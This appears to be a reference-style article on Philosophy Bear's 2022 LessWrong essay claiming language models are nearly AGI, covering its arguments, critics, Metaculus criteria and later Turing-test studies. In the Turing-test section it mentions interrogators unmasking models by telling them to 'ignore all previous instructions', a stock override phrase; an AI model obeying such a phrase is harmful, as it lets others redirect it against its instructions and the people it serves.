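# Philosophy Bear's essay "Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it because we keep shifting ..."

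## What was the essay, and which models was it about?

*Language models are nearly AGIs but we don't notice it* is a short essay that the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 30 December 2022. Philosophy Bear argues that a program combining the abilities of two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM-540B, would be very close to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), lacking only the ability to keep learning after training. According to the essay, people fail to see this because they raise the standard for AGI as machines approach it, often without noticing.

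AGI has no agreed definition, and much of the essay is an argument about which one to use. Loosely, the term means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a human mind, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. Philosophy Bear declines to give a formal definition and instead uses the rule of thumb that a system counts as an AGI if it can "make a reasonable go at" almost all text-only tasks, meaning tasks set and answered in writing. The "nearly" in the title is deliberate, and Philosophy Bear never claims that GPT-3, PaLM or any other model at the time was already an AGI.

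### The publication record

The essay was posted at 05:15 UTC on LessWrong, a site where much of the writing is about reasoning and AI and readers vote posts up or down. An archive listing stored in April 2026 shows it with 105 points and 13 comments (LessWrong, 2022). That is a good reception but not an exceptional one. Sam Ringer's "Models Don't 'Get Reward'", posted about five hours later, has 338 points and 64 comments in the same listing.

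The text was probably older than the LessWrong post. In a preface, Philosophy Bear plans to post "existing work on AI" on LessWrong, editing it along the way, and then to publish the collected essays as a free online book. Philosophy Bear also points readers to a blog on the newsletter site Substack, but doesn't date an earlier version or mark the changes, and the date and wording of the Substack original remain unknown. The argument relies on PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, so the essay cannot have taken its present form before that spring.

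Two companion pieces appeared in the same three days. *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment and its world*, from 29 December, attacks the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program which only manipulates symbols understands nothing. It had 21 points and 43 comments in the same listing, a fifth of the AGI essay's score and more than three times its comments. *Verbal parity*, from 31 December, proposes as a milestone a machine that answers any written input as well as a human would. LessWrong (2023) lists it with 2 points and no comments.

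In the discussion, a reader with the username TAG pointed out that Philosophy Bear had misdescribed Searle's thought experiment. In response, Philosophy Bear thanked TAG in the preface to the AGI essay, opened a corrections section on the Substack page, and attached a rewritten version of the Chinese Room piece to "Verbal parity". The blog's menu still had a page called "Errors and mistakes" in November 2025.

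*Recent advances in natural language processing*, a fourth essay from the same planned book, is a 2019 text that Philosophy Bear reposted under the same preface, apparently some days before the other three. In it, Philosophy Bear describes a change of mind that helps to explain the AGI essay. Philosophy Bear had once assumed that a machine would need something like sight and hearing before it could deal flexibly with language, and that fluent language would be the last stage of AI research. Then programs that learned from text alone began to do well on tests of common sense and school science. By 2019 Philosophy Bear was wondering whether language might be a shortcut to general intelligence.

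### Training, the context window and continuous learning

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, it picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. It answers a question in the same way, by continuing the text of the question.

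The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers whose values are set by training. The training software takes a passage that somebody wrote and runs the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. The software then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the procedure over hundreds of billions of tokens. The parameters stay fixed after training, and they contain whatever the model has learned about French grammar or the dates of battles.

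In use, the model draws on these parameters and on its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Philosophy Bear compares the window to short-term memory and treats what the model learned in training as long-term memory. For GPT-3 and PaLM, the window was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. A 100,000-word novel would fill it about 65 times, so when such a model processes the last chapter, the first has no effect on its output unless someone pastes in a summary. The parameters do not change during a session.

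Continuous learning is the ability to keep adding to long-term memory after training ends. Philosophy Bear describes it as remembering "the important bits of everything it reads", and expects that it would let a model handle much longer texts. A larger context window would also help with long texts, but its contents are lost when the session ends. Developers can also train a new version of a model on newer text, but this is expensive and happens only occasionally, and the model retains nothing from what it reads between versions. Philosophy Bear means something closer to how a person remembers on Friday the useful parts of what they read on Monday.

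The essay doesn't specify a mechanism for long-term memory. A model might learn continuously by changing its own parameters, or it might write notes to an external file and search them later. Philosophy Bear's definition doesn't settle whether note-taking would count as long-term memory, which matters because note-taking is much easier to build.

Changing the parameters is harder. Researchers usually call this problem continual learning. In a talk abstract that *HYBRID DIALECTIC* reproduces, the computer scientist Bing Liu names two obstacles. One is catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the same parameters store everything the model has learned, so adjusting them for new material tends to damage what it learned before. The other is inter-task class separation. A system that learns to recognise cats and dogs in one batch of training and wolves in the next has to tell dogs from wolves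 without having seen the two together. Liu writes that these problems have usually kept continual learners well below the best accuracy possible in theory, and reports recent work that reaches it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later named the same missing ingredient for AGI as Philosophy Bear. At the press briefing for GPT-5's launch in 2025, he said that AGI would arrive when AI systems get continuous learning. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* reports the remark, and its author had never heard Altman single out that gap before.

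### GPT-3 and PaLM-540B

The two models in the essay came from different companies, almost two years apart. The figures below come from the papers that introduced them.

| | GPT-3 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Google |
| Date of paper | May 2020 | April 2022 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 540 billion |
| Text used in training | 300 billion tokens | 780 billion tokens |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

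GPT-3 learned from filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. It mattered more for how people could use it than for its size. Narang and Chowdhery acknowledge in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the later system, that GPT-3 first showed that large language models can do few-shot learning. Before then, developers usually collected thousands of examples of a task and trained a model further on them. With GPT-3, a user could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model would continue the text with its translation. The model's parameters do not change during this. The "learning" lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context window, so it is no substitute for the ability that Philosophy Bear found missing.

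People were connecting GPT-3 with AGI well before the essay. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann introduced a symposium on the new model, *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, and wrote that parts of the technology community hoped, and feared, that GPT-3 was a step towards human-like general intelligence. Zimmermann also quoted *MIT Technology Review*'s verdict that the system was "shockingly good" and "completely mindless".

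PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Google described its training text as a "high-quality corpus", a phrase repeated on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, in a post on whether passing tests shows real ability. PaLM-540B was the largest of several versions that Google trained. In 2022 anybody with an account could try GPT-3, but Google had not opened PaLM to the public, so outsiders knew it mainly through its published test results. Most of the essay's evidence comes from those results, which were close to human scores on some tests of common-sense reasoning.

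By the time the essay appeared, public attention had moved to ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had built on a successor to GPT-3. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, exactly a month before the LessWrong post. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* reflected the mood that December, citing one article which suggested that the chatbot could eliminate Google within two years and another titled "The College Essay is Dead". On LessWrong, a user asked on 30 December whether ChatGPT was already "TAI", or transformative AI. Another post on the forum, *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, went further than Philosophy Bear, and one reader replied that AGI had not arrived, "not even approximately".

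Philosophy Bear's essay never mentions ChatGPT, though some commenters bring it up. The simplest explanation is that Philosophy Bear had written most of the text before ChatGPT came out and did not update the examples, but nothing in the preface confirms this.

### Great Palm

The essay is mainly about a hypothetical model with "the fluency of GPT-3" and the question-answering ability of PaLM-540B, which Philosophy Bear jokingly names the Great Palm. The glossary describes it as "probably buildable with current technology", given a lot of money and a little work. The essay claims that Great Palm would be "very close to being an AGI", and that a second hypothetical model, Great Palm with continuous learning, would be one.

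Philosophy Bear writes that everything in the essay "maybe applies to GPT-3 alone", and invents the hybrid model only "for the avoidance of doubt". If the essay had relied on GPT-3 alone, a critic could have pointed to the many questions that GPT-3 got wrong. PaLM did better on such tests, so that objection is much weaker against the hybrid, and the discussion can move on to whether a model that good at text-only tasks should be called AGI.

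Great Palm, the essay's combination of GPT-3 and PaLM, is odd as a piece of engineering. The glossary calls GPT-3 a "text-generating" model and PaLM a "question-answering" one, but both learned by predicting the next token. PaLM was also larger and learned from more text, so it is hard to say what GPT-3 would contribute, as readers noted under the post. The labels seem to reflect what each model was known for in 2022, when people had seen GPT-3's prose for themselves and had read about PaLM's scores. On that reading, Great Palm is little more than PaLM under another name, so it is safe to claim that somebody could build it, but the hybrid adds less to the argument than it appears to.

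Arguing this way made the essay harder to check, because a reader who thought of a task that Great Palm would fail could not try it. Anyone who wanted to dispute the essay had to reason, as Philosophy Bear had, from the published results of one model and the public behaviour of another.

The version with continuous learning was further off. Philosophy Bear accepts that adding the ability would be "very hard", but would be very surprised if it took anywhere near as long as all the development leading to GPT-3 and PaLM. Philosophy Bear does not claim to be certain that continuous learning was the only gap, but it was the only one that stood out as "obviously and qualitatively missing" from what the two models could do in writing. Philosophy Bear asks readers to post any counterexamples in the comments.

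## Why would a model that handles only text count as a general intelligence?

The argument of the AGI essay has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anything that can make a reasonable go at almost all text-only tasks is a general intelligence.
2. Great Palm with continuous learning could make a reasonable go at almost all text-only tasks.
3. Therefore, Great Palm with continuous learning would be an AGI.

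The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is a claim about what counts as general intelligence, and premise 2 is a prediction about a model that nobody had built. Philosophy Bear offers premise 1 as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, since most people who ever lived could not read but were still generally intelligent. Premise 1 therefore doesn't settle, for example, whether a robot that can cook and climb stairs but can't read is generally intelligent.

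"A reasonable go" is vague. In defending premise 2, Philosophy Bear sometimes uses a higher standard, saying that it is hard to find text-only tasks at which the average human would beat the model. The evidence is MMLU, a large set of exam questions on subjects from law to medicine. But a student who attempts every question in an exam and gets half right has also made a reasonable go at it. This lower standard makes premise 2 easier to defend but premise 1 harder to accept.

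### Helen Keller

A definition of AGI that requires sight or hearing would wrongly exclude some people. Philosophy Bear answers the objection that Great Palm can't draw, play computer games, listen to music or tell an apple from a banana by saying that Helen Keller couldn't either. Keller, the American author and activist, lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months, and nobody doubts that she was a general intelligence.

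That is right, except about the fruit. Keller could have told an apple from a banana by touch, smell or taste. Rapaport (2007) recounts in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* that she used smell to find her way around outdoors, and that before she knew any words she communicated by gesture, with a pull for "come" and a push for "go". Philosophy Bear concedes later in the essay that Keller had touch and taste and could walk through a maze, while the model could only solve a maze that somebody had described to it.

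This concession weakens the argument considerably. Keller's case refutes the claim that every general intelligence can see or hear. But to show that text is enough, Philosophy Bear would need an example of a general intelligence that has only text. Keller had three other senses, moved around, and grew up among people who cared for her and taught her. Her case removes an objection to premise 1 without directly supporting the premise.

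Philosophy Bear notices the gap and considers closing it with a rule that an AGI must be proficient in at least one of the five senses, but rejects the rule as arbitrary. Unlike a demand for sight or hearing, this rule would not exclude deafblind people such as Keller, so the essay's complaint about forgetting disabled people does not apply to it. Whether the rule is arbitrary depends on the reason for it. If understanding a word requires some contact with the things it refers to, then an AGI would need at least one sense, though any one might be enough. Philosophy Bear needs an argument against that view, and gives one only in the companion essay on the Chinese Room.

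Turing (1950) had used Keller to make a more modest point about educating machines. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it, and thought it would not matter much if the machine had no legs or eyes. He wrote that Keller's example shows education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Great Palm's training would meet that condition only loosely, because the software corrects the model's predictions but nobody answers its questions. Turing also left open whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English, and recommended trying both.

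### Turning other tasks into text

Philosophy Bear also answers the objection by arguing that text can carry more than it seems to. A model might analyse music from its notation, or solve a maze from a description. The essay concludes, "We should focus more on content than modality". *Verbal parity* extends the point to pictures. A text that lists the colour of every pixel contains all the information in the image, so the obstacles to handling images as text are only quantitative.

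In 2022 those obstacles were large. Philosophy Bear's example is a 600-by-600 image, which has 360,000 pixels. Even at one token per pixel, a list of them would fill a 2,048-token context window about 176 times. The reply holds in principle, since a longer window would solve this, but Great Palm could not have examined the picture this way.

It also matters who converts the task into text. A camera can produce a list of pixels without understanding anything, so a model that answered questions from the list would have to interpret the image itself. If a person writes that the left branch of a maze is a dead end, the person has already interpreted the image and the model only has to plan the route. Success on a converted task is therefore better evidence when the conversion is mechanical. Some tasks can't be converted at all, since writing instructions for tying a shoelace is not the same as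 tying it. Philosophy Bear can reasonably say that this is a limit on the model's body and not on its intelligence, as we would of a person who had lost the use of their hands.

### Searle and contact with the world

Philosophy Bear's companion essay attacks the best-known argument against understanding through symbols alone, Searle's Chinese Room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts the thought experiment, which Searle published in 1980. He imagines sitting in a room and following a computer program for responding to Chinese characters slipped under the door. His replies convince people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. He argues that the same is true of any computer running such a program, because it handles symbols by their shape and has no access to their meaning.

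Searle did not think that senses would help. When critics suggested connecting the room to sensors, he answered that these would only deliver more symbols. Rapaport cites a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for a different view, that contact with the world does make the difference. If symbols are defined only by other symbols, the definitions are circular. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up word after word and find only more Chinese. On this view, a speaker has to learn at least some words by perceiving what they refer to, which is a good reason for the "at least one sense" rule.

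Philosophy Bear combines two replies to Searle. One is that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. The other, credited to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, is that the room would understand if it worked out its answers from an internal model of how things in the world relate to each other. Such a model is like a weather simulation. Its parts and the relations between them correspond to those of the real thing, and its inputs and outputs have an appropriate causal connection to what it models.

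*Verbal parity* argues that a program could build a model of the world from text because the relations between words mirror the relations between things, so a program that models the language also models the world. False statements complicate this, but even fiction mostly describes a world that works like ours, where people seldom walk on the ceiling. Philosophy Bear also cites a 2021 paper, "Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking", in which GPT-2, trained on chess moves written as text, kept track of where the pieces were. That is good evidence that a model can learn about something beyond the text. But chess is simple enough for its notation to describe completely, and no body of English text describes even a kitchen that well.

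The disagreement with Harnad is about which causal connections are appropriate. Great Palm would be connected to apples through people who had seen apples and written about them. Philosophy Bear would accept this connection as appropriate and Harnad would not, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right.

The first version of the Chinese Room essay treated Searle's program as a lookup table, a list of ready-made answers to every possible input. A commenter, TAG, objected that the room "is not specified as a look up table". Searle had described a book of instructions, which might be as complicated as any program. Philosophy Bear rewrote the essay after this correction but maintained that the conclusion was unaffected. The conclusion may survive, but the argument for it is weaker. If the program is a lookup table, it is enough to say that the room has no model of the world. If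 the program can be anything, it might contain such a model, and Searle would still deny that it understands. Philosophy Bear then has to rely much more on the reply that the whole room understands.

Lookup tables are also a problem for the AGI essay, because premise 1 mentions only performance. A big enough table would count as a general intelligence, even though it would fail the Chinese Room essay's test for understanding. The best defence is that nobody could build one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with an entry for every possible full context window would need about 10^9,623 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real program has to compute its answers, and Philosophy Bear finds it hard to imagine one that answers complex questions well without modelling the world. This is plausible, but it makes premise 1 a claim about what good performance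 is evidence for, rather than about what general intelligence is.

Rapaport thinks Keller's life refutes Searle. When her teacher, Anne Sullivan, first spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand, Keller copied the movements without knowing that words existed. Later, at the well house, Sullivan spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one hand while water ran over the other, and Keller realised that the spelling was a name. Both the word and the water had reached her through touch, as signals in the same nervous system. Rapaport argues that she had linked two kinds of internal symbol, which a computer could also do. The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Searle and Rapaport mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics". Rapaport replied in *Yes, She Was!* (2010) that Ford had misunderstood the theory.

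If Rapaport is right, Searle is wrong, but that only partly helps Philosophy Bear. Great Palm would have only the spelling, whereas many of Keller's symbols came from handling water, dolls and mugs, and by her own account the finger-spelling meant nothing to her until she connected it with them. Her account is weak evidence, since she wrote it many years later, and Rapaport points out that she seemed able to use finger-spelled words for things even before the well house. It helps Philosophy Bear more that she later learned about the visual side of the world through language. Words can evidently help a person understand things they can't sense, at least when they have other senses to start from.

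### The essay's objections to itself

Philosophy Bear answers several other objections, with mixed success. To the objection about common sense, Philosophy Bear replies that PaLM scored about 96% on the Winograd Schema test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it, and that insisting on 100% is special pleading. That is fair, but the more serious worry is whether a test with one fixed format measures common sense in general, and a high score can't settle that.

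Philosophy Bear concedes that there are probably some tasks the model can't do, but doesn't think this rules out general intelligence. If we met aliens, they would probably fail at some things the average human can do, and we would fail at some things they can do, but both species would still be generally intelligent. The comparison works well for scattered failures, but less well when many failures have a single cause, because then they point to a missing ability. Philosophy Bear accepts that one missing ability, continuous learning, is enough to keep Great Palm from being an AGI.

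Philosophy Bear also considers whether a third definition might include Keller and exclude the model, and replies that this is a debate about definitions, but that the range of text-only tasks is "vast, one might even say general". That breadth supports premise 1 better than the Keller example does. People can set written problems about chemistry, divorce, gardening or chess, and a system that handles nearly all of them is clearly not narrow in the way a chess program is. This argument won't persuade somebody who thinks the system doesn't understand what it writes about.

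The replies about unknown gaps and about the difficulty of continuous learning are the weakest. Inviting readers to find other gaps is honest, but it means premise 2 depends on nobody having thought of an exception. The prediction that continuous learning would arrive faster than GPT-3 and PaLM did is only a guess, and the comparison is unclear because it depends on the starting date. PaLM came 72 years after Turing's paper, but only five years after Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind both models, in 2017. If continuous learning took very long to develop, the three-step argument above would be unaffected, but the "nearly" in the title would be hard to defend.

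### Verbal parity

Philosophy Bear proposed verbal parity as a more precise milestone than AGI. The first definition requires a machine to answer any written input as well as a human would. In *Verbal parity*, Philosophy Bear immediately points out two flaws in this definition. Humans vary widely in how well they respond, and only one person can answer some questions, such as what is in Tom Cruise's pocket right now. The second definition requires the machine to outperform 95% of English speakers at every task that someone could set it in English.

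Philosophy Bear says that this version excludes very specific questions and does not demand prize-winning poetry, but is still too vague to measure. It also has a logical problem. A machine that doesn't know the answer to the Tom Cruise question fails because it does no better than the millions of people who don't know it either. The machine also fails any task so easy that nearly everybody gets full marks. The wording "at least as well as" would fix both cases.

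Even with that repair, verbal parity is a far more demanding standard than the one in the AGI essay. Many people could make a reasonable attempt at most tasks that can be set in English, but no human is in the top 5% at all of them. A machine could therefore meet the AGI essay's standard and still be far from verbal parity.

To make the idea measurable, Philosophy Bear wanted to find specific tasks close to verbal parity and set up prediction markets on when machines would be able to do them. Most standard tests were unsuitable because they needed no more than a few thousand tokens of text. Philosophy Bear asked readers to suggest longer tasks and help put them on a forecasting site, but nobody replied under the post.

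### The *Nature* commentary of 2026

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a commentary by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They go further than Philosophy Bear by arguing that existing language models are already general intelligences, but much of their reasoning is similar. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, reports that they don't think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability. They mention the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, instead of Philosophy Bear's aliens. They also had stronger evidence than Philosophy Bear, because by 2026 real models could win gold medals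 at academic olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.

To critics who think that intelligence requires a body, Chen and colleagues reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Hawking is a worse example than Keller for a text-only model, because his illness restricted what he could do and say, but he could see and hear. The main doubt about Great Palm concerns what it takes in. Chen and colleagues also give a closer parallel, a disembodied alien that communicates by radio. Most people would probably call the alien intelligent, but they would be assuming that it had somehow come to understand the world, and critics dispute that language models have done so.

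The philosophy news site Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* drew critical comments on several of their other replies:

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues | Criticism from a commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't set their own goals | Neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions | Will Conner: this barely engages with the view that general intelligence includes forming and pursuing new goals |
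| Models have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to predict what would happen if things were different | Ali Hasan: this conflicts with Searle's argument and doesn't address it |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Elisa Freschi: so large a gap suggests that children learn in a different way |
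| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases | Freschi: models make mistakes of a different kind |

Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve movement. Philosophy Bear also objects to human-centred standards while measuring the model against a literate human, but the criticism applies less to the essay because it offers only a sufficient condition for AGI. Conner added that people who think intelligence requires a body usually care more about getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it than about the body itself. Continuous learning would give Great Palm some of this feedback, but only as text.

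Other critics objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. Philosophy Bear openly favours this theory. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to argue that good answers alone never prove intelligence. When we judge another person intelligent, we also know they have a human brain, and Maudlin considers it sound reasoning, not bias, to take this into account.

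Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, using experimental evidence on how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident ratings. Chen and colleagues would not object to the models reasoning differently, since they don't require a machine to think like a human. The overconfidence is more damaging because it is a failure of performance, which counts against the models even on a behavioural standard.

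In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how the human mind produces its behaviour, but we know that a language model predicts tokens, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain its behaviour without any appeal to understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No computer program could meet that condition, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would suggest that humans don't understand anything either.

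## Which definitions of AGI did the essay invoke, and did the bar move?

The essay names three standards for AGI: the Turing test of 1950 and two lists of tests from the forecasting site Metaculus, one for "weakly general" AI and a stronger one for a fuller kind. Philosophy Bear writes that the concept of AGI "has somewhat metastasized" since Turing, and that the extra demands stop people from recognising how far machines have come.

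In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and has to say which is which. Turing took his benchmark from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. The computer does well if it fools interrogators about as often as the man does. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that the organisers of a 2014 contest mistook this forecast for the pass mark.

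The whole game takes place in writing, so Great Palm could at least play it. Philosophy Bear doesn't know whether the version with continuous learning would pass reliably, but is confident that it would sometimes pass, and would do so more reliably than some humans.

### The weak list and the strong list

Metaculus will count weakly general AI as having arrived when a single software system can do all of the following:

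- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ended in 2019, by fooling half the judges in the three-player game
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande dataset
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
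- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

For the strong list, the system has to do these four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it and everyone can send images and sound
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 with a robot body, following instructions written for people
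- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, the exam questions that Philosophy Bear cites, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a dataset called APPS, with one attempt at each

Philosophy Bear's first complaint is that the lists demand sight, hearing or movement, and so would exclude some disabled people from general intelligence. Four of the eight tests need more than text: the SAT pages, the Atari game, the Turing test with images and sound, and the model car. Each list contains two of these, so a text-only system can't complete either list.

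The conclusion about disabled people is too strong. Metaculus wrote the lists for forecasters, who need to agree afterwards on whether something has happened, and it is easy to agree on whether a model car has been finished. The lists are criteria for closing a question about machines, so they don't determine which people are intelligent. Philosophy Bear can still conclude that a machine could fail both lists and be generally intelligent, which is a weaker claim.

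The other complaint, that the tests are too hard, is correct. Most people would fail the weak list, and almost everybody would fail the strong one. The weak list requires a 75th-percentile SAT score, which about three quarters of the students who take the test don't reach, even though Metaculus describes the weak tests as easy for a typical college-educated human. Metaculus makes a weaker claim about the strong list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction-market site, requires only that "at least some humans" can complete the tests.

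### How models have done on the tests

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four weak tests met, with only the Atari game left. The 2022 scores below come from the papers that introduced GPT-3, PaLM, MMLU and APPS.

| Test | GPT-3 and PaLM by 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
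| Loebner-style Turing test | Never entered; the contest ended before GPT-3 | Met, on Mollick's count, but studies disagree |
| WinoGrande, 90% | GPT-3 78%, PaLM 85% | Met, on Mollick's count |
| SAT mathematics from images | Neither could process images | Met by GPT-4, on Mollick's count |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Neither could see the screen | Outstanding, on Mollick's count |
| Two-hour Turing test with images and sound | Text only | No known pass |
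| Ferrari model | No robot control | No known demonstration |
| MMLU, 90% on average | GPT-3 44%, PaLM 69% | Leading models average above 90% |
| APPS, 90% | GPT-3 under 1% | Developers mostly report harder tests |

Philosophy Bear is right that PaLM scored about 96% on Winograd schemas, the questions about pronouns, but that score is from a different test than the one Metaculus names. The PaLM paper reports 95.9% on the version in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, after Google fine-tuned PaLM (trained it further on examples of the task). With only a few examples in the context window, PaLM scored a little under 90%.

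WinoGrande is a later and larger set of such questions, which its developers filtered to remove wording that gives the answer away. PaLM scored 85% on it with a few examples, compared with about 94% for humans. Philosophy Bear answered doubts about common sense with "near enough is good enough", which is easier to accept for a gap of four points than for one of nine. Mollick counts GPT-3 as having passed the Winograd test, but it scored 78% on WinoGrande, well short of the 90% that Metaculus requires.

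On MMLU, the evidence supports the essay better. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. People recruited online, without special training, averaged 34.5%, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% and PaLM 69.3%. MMLU's developers estimated that specialists, each answering in their own field, would reach 89.8%, just under the average that the strong list requires of a single system. So PaLM beat ordinary people but fell about 20 points short of experts. But exam questions favour a system that has read a great deal, and a high score is weaker evidence that the system could do a lawyer's or a nurse's written work. The requirement of 75% in every subject is also flawed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, so a model could know virology well and still score below 75%.

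The mathematics test is no longer much of an obstacle. According to *hurtling through 2026*, a review of predictions for the year, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are far harder than anything on the SAT.

### Have models passed the Turing test?

Newer models have passed some versions of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. They judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% when the prompt did little more than tell it to seem human. The 73% result supports Philosophy Bear's remark that a model could pass more reliably than some humans.

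Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. In their test, which had no time limit, 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. In the parlour game that Turing used as his benchmark, only 16 of 37 could tell the man from the woman. They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but in their own data the length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right. They also report that Jones and Bergen repeated their study with 15-minute games, in which interrogators were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5. The model and the prompt are likelier explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was old by then and was instructed to answer in formal language, whereas GPT-4.5 had done well by using slang.

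A Finnish experiment also counts against the time-limit explanation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text than English. They had the model write its own prompt and ran 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In the end, 47% of judges were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. Many went wrong because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. However, each judge asked only about five questions while also answering another player's, so the games tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests. With so few games, the result also doesn't rule out that judges have some ability to spot the machine.

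None of these experiments settles the Metaculus tests. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, but most participants in these studies were ordinary volunteers. Experts might do better. The most accurate interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study typed nonsense or used known tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, although people who thought of these tactics may have been better judges anyway.

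Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weak list and 8 November 2030 for the strong one. In 2023, forecasters had expected AI to complete the weak list in January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. After that month, the list's requirement for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was still unmet, although a specialised program had already beaten the game. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) described that program more than a year before the weak list existed. Completing the list is harder than beating the game alone because one system has to pass all four tests, but the delay may also reflect how little reason AI companies have to work on an old video game.

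### Did anyone raise the bar?

The dates don't fit the essay's claim that we keep shifting the bar very well. A Metaculus user opened the weak-list question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on 18 January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper and more than two years before PaLM, so nobody wrote the weak list to deny credit to either model.

The history of the strong list is less clear. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened on 23 August 2020, after GPT-3 but before PaLM and ChatGPT. The version Philosophy Bear quotes includes APPS, which came out in 2021, so somebody must have changed the tests after the question opened. If the original tests were easier, the change would be a real case of bar-shifting and a better example than the comparison with Turing.

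Philosophy Bear also leaves out a demanding standard that is older than both lists. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese business article on how to tell when AGI has arrived, splits this definition into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely unaided. Great Palm would have failed all three. It could only respond to text, and its context window held about three pages. So a company trying to build AGI had set a bar well above "a reasonable go" before GPT-3 existed.

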